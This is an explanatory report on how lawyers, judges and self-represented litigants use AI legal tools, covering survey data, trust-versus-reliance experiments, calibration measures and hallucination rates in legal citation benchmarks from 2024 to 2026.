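# Trust in AI tools for legal work and the effect of humanlike descriptions on reliance

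## How lawyers and the public use AI for legal questions

Lawyers, judges and people without a lawyer now use artificial intelligence to look up law, summarise documents, draft court papers and decide what to do about a dispute. Such software is a legal decision-support tool, meaning that it informs a legal decision that a person then makes. One company may sell its product as an "AI associate", after the title of a junior lawyer in a firm, while another sells nearly the same product as search-and-drafting software. The description would matter if the job title led people to check the output less. A human associate has studied law, works under a partner who reviews drafts, and can lose a licence for inventing a case. The software faces no such penalty, and its errors often look different from a junior lawyer's.

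### Kinds of tool

AI research assistants are built into the commercial databases that law firms already pay for, such as Westlaw and Lexis. They give written answers to questions typed in ordinary language, with links to cases and statutes. Drafting tools produce contracts, letters and court papers. Contract-review tools compare a document with a firm's preferred terms and mark the differences. Prediction tools use past cases to estimate how a new case may end or what it may be worth. General chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are not designed specifically for law, but they also answer legal questions, at little or no cost.

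Many products combine several of these functions, and some have names that suggest a colleague. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed American federal judges, included CoCounsel, Protégé, Harvey and Vincent AI in its list of legal products.

AI can also help courts review requests for default judgments, which are rulings for the plaintiff because the defendant never responded. American courts review millions of these requests a year. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 debt-collection cases in which a Los Angeles court had granted a default judgment. They found defects that should have prevented judgment in 4% of the cases, and inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount in another 10%. They then tested an AI assistant that gives citations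 for its findings. The largest reductions were 62% in reviewers' errors and 34% in their time, on the requirements that take the most searching through documents. A similar assistant for jurors might organise the evidence or explain a legal test, though jurors would have less training to spot its mistakes.

*Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues, 2026) explains that the EU's AI Act classes AI tools as high-risk if they assist judges or propose settlements between parties. Developers must test and assess high-risk tools before selling them. A chatbot that advises citizens about legal problems falls into a lower category, although a person may lose a case by following its advice.

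### What a language model does, and what retrieval adds

Most of the newer products contain a language model, a program that takes a text and computes the probability of each possible next word or word fragment. It picks a probable one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Developers train the model on a very large body of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers so that its predictions better match that text. Further training, on example answers and on ratings of answers, makes the model follow instructions and work through problems in steps.

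Legal writing suits this method because contracts, complaints and opinions follow set patterns. But the same fluency produces hallucinations, which are plausible statements that are false or have no source, such as an invented court case. An American case citation has a fixed form, with two party names, a volume number, an abbreviated series title, a page and a year. A model trained on many citations can fill in every part plausibly even if no such case exists, because generating the citation does not involve looking up the case. The risk is greater where the training text contained little on the point, as with a minor ruling of a local court. Training also tends to reward answering over admitting ignorance. Readers cannot tell the resulting guess from a well-supported statement by its wording, because both are written in the same confident prose.

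Retrieval adds a look-up step that a language model lacks on its own. Before the model writes an answer, the software searches a database for passages that match the question, by keyword or by a numerical measure of similarity in meaning. It gives the model the question and the best matches, with an instruction to answer from those passages and cite them. The model then has real cases to work from, the law can be more recent than its training text, and the user has links to open. Many general chatbots now do something similar with the open web, so part of the difference between a legal tool and a chatbot is what each one searches.

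Errors can still enter at either stage. The search may return a case from the wrong state, a decision that a higher court later overruled, or a passage that uses the same words as the question but concerns another rule. The model may misreport a good source, for instance by presenting the losing side's argument as the court's holding, or fill a gap in the passages with something from its training. Retrieval makes invented cases less likely, but it does less to prevent citations to real cases that don't support the claim, which are harder to notice. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) cites tests in which commercial legal research tools still gave incorrect or unsupported answers to a substantial share of questions.

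### From a question to a filed document

Suppose a tenant in New York moves out, the landlord keeps the deposit, and the tenant's lawyer asks an AI research assistant whether the tenant can sue for its return. Before submitting the question, the lawyer can check that it includes the facts that matter, such as the date of the move and the wording of the lease. The software then runs its search and passes a few sources to the model. If the product displays those sources, the lawyer can check whether they include the governing New York statute and recent New York decisions.

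After the model writes its answer, the lawyer can verify it most directly, by checking it against an independent source before relying on it. The lawyer opens each cited case to confirm that it exists, reads the relevant passage and checks whether courts still follow it. Asking the chatbot whether its citations are genuine is no substitute, because the reply may come from the same process that produced them.

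Next the lawyer asks the AI tool for a draft complaint and checks its account of events against the lease, letters and bank records. Someone then signs and files the complaint. In 2026, New York's court system adopted a model rule that individual judges may apply. Williams writes that a signature under this rule certifies that the signer has carefully reviewed an AI-assisted filing. The rule also covers parties without a lawyer. A tenant acting alone would follow the same steps, but probably without a subscription to a legal database or the training to judge whether a real case helps their claim.

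Even a careful review of this kind can miss errors. Williams separates errors of commission, which are present in the draft, from errors of omission, which are not. A reviewer can check the draft for fabricated citations, misquotations and misstated holdings, but can find a controlling case that the tool missed only by redoing the research that the tool was meant to save. One New York judge has called one such omission, the neglect of controlling appellate authority, a major problem in AI-generated filings.

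Newer tools can work as agents, running several searches, choosing among the results and writing the draft before a person sees anything. The lawyer in the example would then have to choose to go back through the intermediate steps, if the product shows them.

### Who uses these tools

For lawyers, Williams starts with a survey in which the share of legal professionals using generative AI (AI that produces text or other content) rose from 14% to 26% in 2025. Newer surveys give much higher figures. In 8am's *2026 Legal Industry Report* (2026), 69% of about 1,300 respondents used general-purpose AI for work, up from 31% a year earlier, and 42% used tools made for law. According to Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026), 70% of attorneys at law firms use AI at least weekly, and the share using it three or more times a week rose from 27% to 47% in a year. Bloomberg Law's *83%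 of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026), based on a June survey of more than 700 lawyers, gives the highest figure, 83%.

These figures are not directly comparable because the surveys drew on different groups of people and asked different questions: whether someone uses AI at all, how often, or whether their employer has adopted it. Williams also quotes a figure of roughly 40% for 2026, which looks low beside the others. It comes from Thomson Reuters' *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026), where 40% of respondents, who worked in tax, accounting, risk, fraud and government as well as law, said their organisation uses generative AI, up from 22%. 8am sells software to law firms and has a commercial interest in the subject. Still, AI use rose steeply in every survey that compares two years, and it seems safe to say that most American lawyers now use AI at work in some way.

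Law firms have adopted AI more slowly than individual lawyers. Only 46% of firms in the 8am survey had implemented general-purpose tools, so some lawyers are probably using AI that their firm never chose. LawNext's *AI Adoption Among Legal Professionals Has More Than Doubled in a Year* (2026) reports from the same survey that most firms have no formal AI policy or training programme. Thomson Reuters found that 80% of legal professionals who use generative AI use it for legal research, where an invented case does the most direct damage.

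The best evidence on judges comes from a survey by Jaitley and colleagues, who randomly sampled 502 of the 1,738 federal judges in the courts they studied. In December 2025, 112 of the sampled judges (22%) replied. More than 60% had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily, and 38.4% never had. Legal research was the most common purpose, at 30%. The judges used products made for law more often than general chatbots. Nearly half said that court administrators had not offered them any training. Because the response rate was low, judges with strong feelings for or against AI may be over-represented. The survey is still a better guide than the National Center for State Courts study covered in Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*, because it sampled judges at random. Every judge in the National Center's study used generative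 AI, but the researchers had sought out early adopters.

Legal aid organisations, which serve people who cannot afford a lawyer, also seem to have adopted AI quickly. Williams reports that in a 2024 Illinois survey, 90% of legal aid professionals made little or no use of AI, and that a year later 74% reported using it. The figures come from different surveys of different people, so the size of the change is uncertain.

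AI use is harder to measure among self-represented litigants, who go to court without a lawyer, and researchers have mostly inferred it from what they file. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) found that the self-represented share of federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases, held at around 11% for two decades and then rose to 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) reports almost the same rise, from 11.33% before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to 16.94% after it. Both studies draw on the same federal database, so their agreement provides less support than two independent sources would. Neither shows that AI caused the increase, though the timing fits, and Shah and Levy found the growth in cases that depend on a well-organised factual story, such as civil rights and consumer credit claims. They found almost none in patent or securities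 cases.

Shah and Levy ran an AI-text detector on 1,600 federal civil complaints. It flagged AI-generated text in 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. Cohen-Sasson used a different measure and put the share at 13.9% of complaints by self-represented litigants in two large categories of case, excluding those written on a court's standard form.

AI use may be heavier in state courts, which handle nearly all American cases. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* (November 2026) reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints researchers examined in Santa Clara County, California, up from almost none in 2022. Among self-represented litigants, the share rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026, while for complaints filed by attorneys it was about a third, according to Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged*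 (2026). The headline count excludes debt-collection suits, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026).

All these percentages depend heavily on the detector. The Stanford team found that one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings, so they calibrated their own estimate against filings in which judges had found fake citations. The upward trend is more trustworthy than any single figure. Filings also cover only disputes that reach a court, so these data exclude people who ask a chatbot about a lease dispute and then give up or pay.

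### How to read the statistics

Cohen-Sasson found that courts dismissed 61.1% of the complaints flagged as AI-drafted and 53.6% of the others. People who chose to use AI may have had weaker claims to begin with, so the difference doesn't show that AI drafting caused more dismissals. Random assignment removes this problem. Suppose researchers show 400 people the same flawed legal memo and randomly assign each person to read either that an "AI associate" wrote it or that drafting software did. The two groups should then be similar in age, legal knowledge and liking for technology. If one group accepts the memo clearly more often, the wording is the likely cause.

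An effect size measures how large a difference is. It can be a gap in percentage points, such as the 7.5 points between the two dismissal rates. For ratings on a scale, researchers often use Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out individual ratings are. If average trust is 4.8 in one group and 4.5 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1.5, then *d* is 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

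A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is not the probability that the effect is unreal, and it does not measure the effect's importance. In Cohen-Sasson's data, which cover about 2.8 million filings, the self-represented share of labour cases rose by only 0.61 percentage points, yet the p-value was below 0.001. With that many cases, even a slight change can be statistically significant.

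In a small study, a p-value above 0.05 may mean either that there is no effect or that the study had too few participants to detect it. A Bayes factor helps to separate these possibilities. It is the probability of the observed data if there is an effect, divided by their probability if there is none. A value of 6 means the data are six times as probable if there is an effect, one-sixth means they are six times as probable if there is none, and a value near 1 means they are about equally probable either way. The result depends on how large an effect the researchers assumed in advance, so they should state that assumption. If someone initially thought an effect was as likely as not, a Bayes factor of 6 should move them to odds of six to one in its favour.

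## Why trust and reliance are not the same

Trust is the attitude of expecting a tool or adviser to be competent, reliable or honest, and reliance is the behaviour of acting on its output. A lawyer may open an AI research tool every morning because the firm pays for it and still expect wrong answers, so surveys of how many lawyers use AI do not measure what those lawyers think of it. A job title such as "AI associate" could improve lawyers' opinion of a product without changing how often they check its work, or it could change how often they check without improving their opinion.

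### From belief to action

Lee and See distinguished trust from reliance in *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on people who work with machines such as autopilots and factory controllers. They defined trust as the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will further a person's goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could be harmed. Earlier authors had used the word for an attitude, a willingness to take a risk, or the risky act itself. Lee and See separated these with a framework from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, a lawyer who believes that an AI research assistant searches an up-to-date database may come to trust it to give good answers, and then plan to use it for the next motion. The lawyer relies on it only when filing a brief that contains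 its citations.

Circumstances often keep people's reliance on a tool from matching their trust in it. Lee and See mention workload, self-confidence, lack of time and the effort of using the automation. Suppose a lawyer with a brief due in two hours caught the firm's drafting tool inventing a case last month. The lawyer still generates a draft, reads it once and files it, relying heavily on a tool they do not much trust. A colleague thinks the same tool is excellent but opens every case it cites, as they would with any draft, and acts only on what the cases confirm. Someone who judged the two by a trust questionnaire would wrongly expect the colleague to be more likely to file a fake citation.

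People without a lawyer may have even less choice. A tenant who doubts a chatbot's account of the law may still follow it if the alternative is to file nothing.

Trust can also be too general to guide behaviour well. Lee and See use "functional specificity" to mean how much a person's trust distinguishes between the parts of a system. A lawyer with specific trust might accept a tool's search results but doubt its summaries of them. Someone who trusts or distrusts "AI" as a whole will probably treat both alike, although search results and summaries fail in different ways.

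### Performance trust and moral trust

A client may think a lawyer is brilliant but also suspect the lawyer of padding the bill. *Dissociated Responses to AI* (Aydin and Malle, 2024) measures these two kinds of trust separately. Performance trust is the expectation that an adviser is competent and reliable, while moral trust is the expectation that the adviser is ethical, sincere and benevolent.

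Lee and See list three bases for trust in automation: performance (what it does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Purpose offers one way to make sense of questions about software's sincerity. Software has no motives of its own, but doubts about its purpose are partly doubts about the people behind it. A lawyer might find a tool's answers accurate and still worry that the vendor will keep confidential documents or favour its own publications in the search results.

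A single trust score can hide such differences. In *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), a study of financial advice, participants rated advice in the style of an online community higher than AI-style advice on its message and safety, but lower on the source's knowledge. These differences largely cancelled out, and overall trust in the two styles did not differ significantly.

The two kinds of trust may also affect behaviour differently. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), participants made an approve-or-reject decision before and after talking with an AI. With the initial decision controlled for, trust in the AI's competence was the only form of trust that predicted the final decision. The relationship was modest (p = 0.040), but it suggests that a product description that makes a tool seem kind or sincere may affect decisions less than one that makes it seem expert.

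### A parole case and an insanity plea

Aydin and Malle's two experiments are the most direct evidence on trust and persuasion in a legal setting. They wrote six dilemmas based on real American cases, tested them on 162 people to find ones that divided opinion evenly, and kept two. In one, participants judged whether a prisoner should get parole, and in the other, whether a court should accept an insanity plea. Participants marked their view on a scale from 0 to 100, read an argument for one side, and marked their view again. Aydin and Malle measured persuasion by how far participants moved towards the argument. Some participants read that the argument came from a "legal advisor", and others read that the same argument came from an "AI legal advisor".

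In the first experiment, each of the 196 participants judged both cases with the same type of adviser. In the parole case, an argument for release raised support by 5.1 points and an argument against lowered it by 8.9. For the insanity plea, the corresponding shifts were 8.8 and 7.3 points. The adviser's label made no significant difference in either case. For parole, the Bayes factor was 0.25, meaning the data were four times as likely if the label had no effect. Aydin and Malle call this strong evidence, though by the usual conventions it is moderate. For the insanity plea, the factor was 0.51, which is largely inconclusive.

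Participants also rated how much they approved of the adviser giving the advice, and the label did seem to affect these ratings. For the insanity plea, average approval was 59.0 for the human and 49.1 for the AI, a statistically significant difference. For parole, the averages were 62.0 and 54.1, but that difference could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.064).

In the second experiment, each of 211 participants judged one case and read opposing arguments, one from a human and one from an AI, in random order. Even in this direct comparison, both advisers again shifted opinion by similar amounts, and the Bayes factors (0.16 for parole and 0.17 for the insanity plea) favoured no difference by about six to one. Yet approval was clearly lower for the AI, by 11.5 points for parole and 23.3 for the insanity plea.

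This time participants also filled in a trust questionnaire, scored from 0 to 5.

| Type of trust | Human adviser | AI adviser | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance trust | 3.47 | 3.14 | 0.33 |
| Moral trust | 3.48 | 2.54 | 0.94 |

The gap in moral trust was nearly three times the gap in performance trust, and it also seems to explain why participants approved of the AI less. When Aydin and Malle adjusted for performance trust, the AI's deficit in approval shrank by about half, but it disappeared when they adjusted for moral trust. Participants apparently thought the AI was fairly capable of making the argument but did not accept it as a moral adviser on someone's liberty.

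How much a participant trusted an adviser was almost unrelated to how far the adviser moved their opinion. The correlations were between −0.10 and 0.03, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship. The true relationship may be stronger, because a change between two marks on a slider is a noisy measure, and noise pulls correlations towards zero. The side-by-side design may also have enlarged the trust gap, which was smaller among participants who rated the AI first.

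The experiments compare a human with an AI, not an AI that sounds like a person with one that sounds like a program, so they cannot show what calling a product an "associate" would do. Aydin and Malle also chose the cases because either answer was defensible. Someone who moves nine points towards a reasonable argument on a balanced question has not accepted an error, so the results cannot show whether the same person would accept an invented precedent. The participants were onlookers with nothing at stake, and every argument was well made. People might respond differently to the human and the AI if the arguments were weak, and Aydin (2024), a master's thesis also titled *Dissociated Responses to AI*, describes a third study on this question, then under way.

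### The same split outside law

In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) found a similar pattern with everyday dilemmas. In one, a person has promised to sell an uncle an old laptop for $200 and then learns that it would sell for $300 online. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but some of the 189 British participants read that it came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a philosopher with a doctorate. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable (57.6 out of 100, against 51.1 for ChatGPT), yet the advice influenced both groups about equally. In a dissertation, Wolff likewise found that AI and human advice had a similar influence on moral decisions.

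A second experiment by Landes and colleagues changed trust directly. The 490 participants first put their own questions to an AI that gave either useful or absurd answers. For example, the absurd version recommended daily interpretive dance to one person who asked about lazy teammates. Participants rated the absurd version as much less trustworthy. But when it then gave sensible advice on a dilemma, they followed that advice about as much as people who had seen only good answers.

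The third experiment, with 663 participants, varied the reasons given for the advice. A recommendation to sell the laptop online that gave no reasons and only restated the facts moved people as much as one with good reasons. Absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and resent a low price, pushed them about seven points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether a piece of advice "seems good enough" and then defer to it. If lawyers and litigants do the same, a check for obvious nonsense would let a hallucinated case through, whatever they think of AI in general.

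### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Researchers have disagreed for years about whether people are too suspicious of advice from machines or too willing to accept it. Experiments have found both algorithm aversion, a reluctance to trust or use a machine's advice when similar human advice would be acceptable, and algorithm appreciation, a greater reliance on a machine's advice than on a person's.

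Whether people prefer AI or a human depends partly on the task. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of many others), pooled 163 studies with about 82,000 participants. People preferred AI, by a Cohen's *d* of 0.27, when they saw it as more capable than humans and saw no need for a decision tailored to the individual. Otherwise they preferred humans, by 0.50. On this account, a lawyer could consistently welcome AI for searching a thousand leases and object to it for deciding who gets parole. However, the effects vary too widely for these averages to predict the result of any single study well. Even under the conditions that favour AI, an estimated 80% of true effects would fall between −0.14 and 0.67, according to the paper's supplement, where a negative value means a preference for humans. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined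 440 results on consumers and found a small average aversion to AI, with a *d* of −0.21. They argue that this aversion depends strongly on context, changes quickly, and is often an artifact of how researchers study it.

A study's conclusion can be an artifact of what it measures. Aydin and Malle would have reported algorithm aversion if they had collected only trust and approval ratings, and equal treatment of AI and human advice if they had collected only changes of opinion. They suggest that people process the content of advice and judge its source by partly separate routes, so aversion and appreciation can occur together. Their data show aversion in attitudes alongside equal treatment in opinions, but not appreciation, since the AI was never more persuasive than the human adviser.

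*Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview study of students, found both reliance without trust and trust without reliance. The students relied heavily on AI even though they doubted its competence, citing hallucinations and shallow reasoning. They trusted human experts more but relied on them little. The study attributes this pattern to social factors. Students rated AI low on knowledge but high on social ease, while social barriers discouraged them from approaching the experts. Interviews cannot establish how common this is, but a client might likewise trust a solicitor more than a chatbot and still ask the chatbot because it is free and available late at night.

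People can rely on AI either more or less than they say they trust it. *AI aversion or appreciation?* found stronger appreciation in studies of attitudes than in studies of behaviour, which is roughly the opposite of what Aydin and Malle found.

### How well trust predicts reliance

Trust is still related to how people behave. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies of people's trust in automation and how much they depended on it, and found that the average correlation across people was quite low. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a moderate correlation of 0.425 between ratings of trust in an AI system and agreement with its advice, which means that trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in agreement. The study also found that people with less trust made more use of the underlying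 evidence. One participant said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, found a much stronger link between trust and reliance. Laypeople answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses each worked through 30 problems. On each problem, they gave an answer, saw a simulated AI's recommendation, gave a final answer, learned the correct one, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. When participants initially disagreed with the AI, the correlation between trust and switching to its answer was between 0.80 and 0.95, depending on the task. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

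These results are less contradictory than they look. Srinivasan and Thomason pooled all the decisions made at each level of trust and correlated the averages, which smooths out individual differences and produces much higher correlations than comparing individuals does. Their trust question also covered only the AI's help with one task, and participants answered it just after seeing whether the AI had been right. Aydin and Malle asked about an adviser's competence and character after one argument on a question with no correct answer.

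Performance trust probably guides reliance where people get quick feedback on a repeated task, but legal work seldom provides that. A lawyer may not learn for weeks that a citation was wrong, and may never learn that the tool missed a better case. Srinivasan and Thomason also did not assign trust at random in this comparison, so part of the link between trust and reliance may reflect the kind of person who trusts AI. Landes and colleagues did manipulate trust and found no effect on persuasion, but they used dilemmas without a right answer.

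### What a study must record to show reliance

A trust rating records a person's attitude when asked. A stated intention, such as "I would follow this advice", records what people expect to do before they face any deadline or cost. Studies of whether laypeople would act on a chatbot's legal advice often go no further than stated intentions. An observed choice is better evidence of reliance, but it is also incomplete. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that records of real conversations show what users type next but leave their beliefs and later decisions largely unobserved. A user who thanks a chatbot and closes the window may then file the document it drafted, phone a lawyer or do nothing.

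Even a recorded decision may not show whether the reliance was appropriate, meaning that the person accepted right output and rejected wrong output. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure this. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often people changed their answer after seeing its advice. Neither figure shows whether reliance was appropriate unless we also know when the AI was right. For example, a lawyer who accepts 90% of a tool's citations has relied on it appropriately only if the other 10% are the fake ones. Over-reliance (accepting wrong output) and under-reliance (rejecting correct output) need separate counts. Of the 22 experiments, 13 reported over-reliance and only eight reported under-reliance.

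Whether someone relied on a tool also depends on what they thought before seeing its answer. If a lawyer already knows the limitation period and the tool gives the same figure, their agreement is not evidence of reliance. For this reason, 20 of the 22 experiments used a two-step design, in which people answer alone, see the AI's advice, and may then revise. Srinivasan and Thomason also used this design. But many lawyers ask the tool before they have formed a view, so making them commit to an answer first may make them more critical than they would be in ordinary practice. Researchers can also use a control group that works without AI to find out what people would have decided alone.

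By these standards, Aydin and Malle's experiments support a claim about persuasion, and Srinivasan and Thomason's support one about over-reliance, at least among doctors using a simulated assistant. To show that a humanlike product description causes over-reliance, researchers would have to assign the description at random, include errors they know about, and record who accepts them. *Trustworthy FinAInce* recommends recording verification as well as acceptance and rejection. That seems especially important in law, where two readers may accept the same correct citation, one after opening the case and the other without checking it.

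Legal experiments of this kind face two further difficulties. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments used novices or crowd workers, so the existing measures have seldom been tested on professionals. Most also used tasks with one right answer, where participants could only accept or reject the AI's answer. A legal memo from a generative tool may contain a sound argument, a real case that does not support it, and a quotation that is nearly accurate. A reader can keep some of this and rewrite the rest, so recording only whether they accepted the memo would miss most of the reliance. Researchers can instead plant specific errors and check whether each one remains in the reader's final version, but they then learn only about those errors.

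## How much reliance the tools' error rates justify

Lawyers usually know at most how often a tool fails on a kind of task, not which of its answers are wrong. They have to decide how much to check based on that error rate, how much harm an error would do, and how likely they are to notice it.

### Calibration and appropriate reliance

Calibration is the match between a person's confidence in a tool and what the tool can do on a given task. The simplest measure is a subtraction:

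*calibration gap = the person's confidence − the tool's accuracy*

A lawyer who is 95% confident in a tool's answers about tenancy law, when only 80% of them are right, is overconfident by 15 percentage points. The same lawyer might be underconfident about the tool's summaries of leases, so each task needs its own accuracy figure. The tool's tone is a poor guide to its accuracy, since Williams cites Dahl and colleagues (2024), who found that the confidence language models expressed did not track their accuracy.

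Appropriate reliance depends on what the person does with each individual answer. Two rates show how far someone falls short of it:

*over-reliance = wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers*

*under-reliance = right answers rejected ÷ all right answers*

Suppose a research tool gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong, and three lawyers each decide which to accept.

| Lawyer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Correct decisions |
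|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 78 of 80 | 17 of 20 | 85% | 2.5% | 81 |
| Ben | 66 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 20% | 17.5% | 82 |
| Cara | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80% | 20% | 68 |

Cara has read that the tool is 80% accurate, so she accepts 80 of its 100 answers, picked at random. On average, 64 of those will be right and 16 wrong. Her confidence matches the tool's average accuracy, but she cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. She would have made more correct decisions (80) by accepting all 100 answers.

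Ana and Ben make almost the same number of correct decisions, so they would look equal if a study reported only their accuracy. But 18% of the answers Ana accepts are wrong, only slightly below the tool's own error rate of 20%, compared with 6% of the answers Ben accepts. Ben also rejects 14 good answers and has to redo that research. His approach is better if a wrong answer is worse than a repeated search, as it normally is in a court filing.

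Raees and Papangelis describe a newer pair of measures, used in nearly half the experiments they reviewed, that leave out cases where the person had already reached the tool's answer alone:

*relative AI reliance = switches to the tool's right answer ÷ cases where the person was wrong and the tool right*

*relative self-reliance = own right answers kept ÷ cases where the person was right and the tool wrong*

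Suppose Ben first answers alone and gets ten questions wrong that the tool gets right. If he then switches to the tool's answer on seven of them, his relative AI reliance is 70%.

### When a check is worth its cost

Williams takes three quantities from risk analysis: how often a failure occurs, how severe it is, and how likely someone is to catch it before it does harm. Together with the cost of checking, they give a simple rule. Check an output when

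*p × d × L > C*

where *p* is the chance that the output is wrong, *d* is the chance that the check catches the error, *L* is the loss that catching it would prevent, and *C* is the cost of the check.

Suppose 2% of a tool's case citations are invented, and filing an invented one would cost $5,000 in penalties and wasted work. Looking up a citation costs $10 of a lawyer's time and catches 95% of inventions. The expected benefit of each lookup is 0.02 × 0.95 × $5,000, or $95, which exceeds the $10 cost, so the lawyer should look up every citation. Lookups would cost more than they save only if the error rate fell below $10 ÷ (0.95 × $5,000), or about one citation in 475.

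Reading the whole opinion to see whether it supports the argument is a separate check. Suppose it costs $150, the citation has a 5% chance of not supporting the point, and a careful reader would notice the problem 80% of the time. For the court filing, the expected benefit is $200, so the lawyer should read the case. For an internal memo where the same mistake would cost $1,000, the expected benefit is $40, so the lawyer might reasonably read only the cases that matter most.

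The loss has to include harm to the client, the opponent and the court, and lawyers' professional duties may require a check even where this calculation would not. The rule also needs care when *d* is low. A tenant without legal training may be unlikely to notice that a real case is irrelevant, which makes checking look pointless but does not make relying on the answer safer. Williams lists other options for a lawyer whose checks would be time-consuming, such as declining the task, doing it without the tool, or using the tool only for parts that someone can verify. Williams also mentions a "verification-value paradox", in which checking uses up most of the time the tool saved.

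### How small error rates add up

A document usually contains many citations, and one bad one may be enough to cause trouble. If each citation has a chance *p* of being invented, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in a document with *n* citations is

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If a tool fabricates 2% of its citations, a brief with 12 citations has a 21.5% chance of containing at least one fabrication, and a brief with 40 has a 55% chance. To keep the risk for the 12-citation brief below 1%, the tool could fabricate no more than about one citation in 1,200.

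Real systems behave much as the formula predicts. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight systems that retrieve legal text before answering, and split each answer into separate factual claims. The system with the lowest rate of unsupported claims used GPT-5. On questions about the EU's data protection regulation, only 1.5% of its claims lacked support in the source law. But its answers averaged about 18 claims, and 20.1% of them contained at least one unsupported claim, compared with the formula's 24%. On Luxembourg's civil code, where answers were shorter, 1.2% of claims were unsupported and 8.3% of answers contained at least one, compared with a predicted 8.7%. The predictions are slightly too high partly because errors cluster, so some answers contain several and more answers contain none than if errors occurred at random.

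A vendor could truthfully advertise that system as 98.5% accurate even though one in five of its answers contained something unsupported. A lawyer comparing products therefore needs to know whether an error rate is per claim, per citation or per answer.

### Error rates in tests from 2024 to 2026

The most widely quoted figures are now out of date. Dahl and colleagues asked general-purpose models about federal court cases and found hallucination rates from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2, according to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026). Magesh and colleagues (2025) found hallucinations on 17% to 33% of queries to commercial legal research tools, some of which vendors had marketed as hallucination-free. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) repeats these findings and argues from more recent tests that the problem persists. It does persist, but the kind of error has changed.

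**Invented citations.** Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave 92 drafting tasks to eight successive default models of the free version of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 case citations. They counted a citation as fabricated if the case did not exist or the name belonged to a different case. The rate fell from around 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.23% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, from late 2025. At 6.57%, a document with 12 citations has a 56% chance of containing a fabrication. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, so reviewers have more work to do.

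The strongest current models do far better. In November 2026, *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 33 models on questions from Thai court decisions. Answering from memory, with no search tool, Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections of Thai statutes and invented none. Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940, and Gemini 4 Argon one of 3,692. Some small open models were very unreliable, and the worst invented 53% of its citations.

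When the count is zero, a common rule of thumb puts the upper limit on the true rate at three divided by the number of trials, which is about one citation in 2,000 for Fable 5.1. Even at that limit, checking only whether a citation exists would cost more than it saved in the $10 example above. American case law is probably harder than Thai statutes, because a model has to recall one of millions of case names and page numbers. Still, with the best models, the main reason to open a cited case is now to check whether it supports the model's statement.

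AI models cite real law that does not support the claim much more often than they invent law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) classified 5,140 citations from 15 models. Of these, 53.2% were correct, 45.2% pointed to a real provision that did not support the claim, and only 1.6% pointed to a provision that did not exist. Checking only that each provision exists would have caught about one error in thirty. GPT-5.4 had the highest share of correct citations, at 90.3%.

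**Incomplete answers.** *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from the evaluation company Vals AI, tested 13 models released between February and June 2026 on 413 American legal research questions. The models could search the web and a database of court opinions. Practising attorneys wrote an average of 9.4 requirements for each question, and an answer passed only if it met all of them and its sources were genuine. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, passed on 42.9% of questions and scored 85.4% with partial credit.

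Errors add up across requirements here too, but they cluster more strongly in certain questions. If a model met each of nine or so requirements independently 85% of the time, it would meet all of them on less than a quarter of questions. Claude Opus 4.8 met all of them on nearly half, which suggests that it gets many questions entirely right and fails badly on others. The average pass rate across the models also varied by field of law, from 44.2% for health law to 14.9% for family law, where many people have no lawyer.

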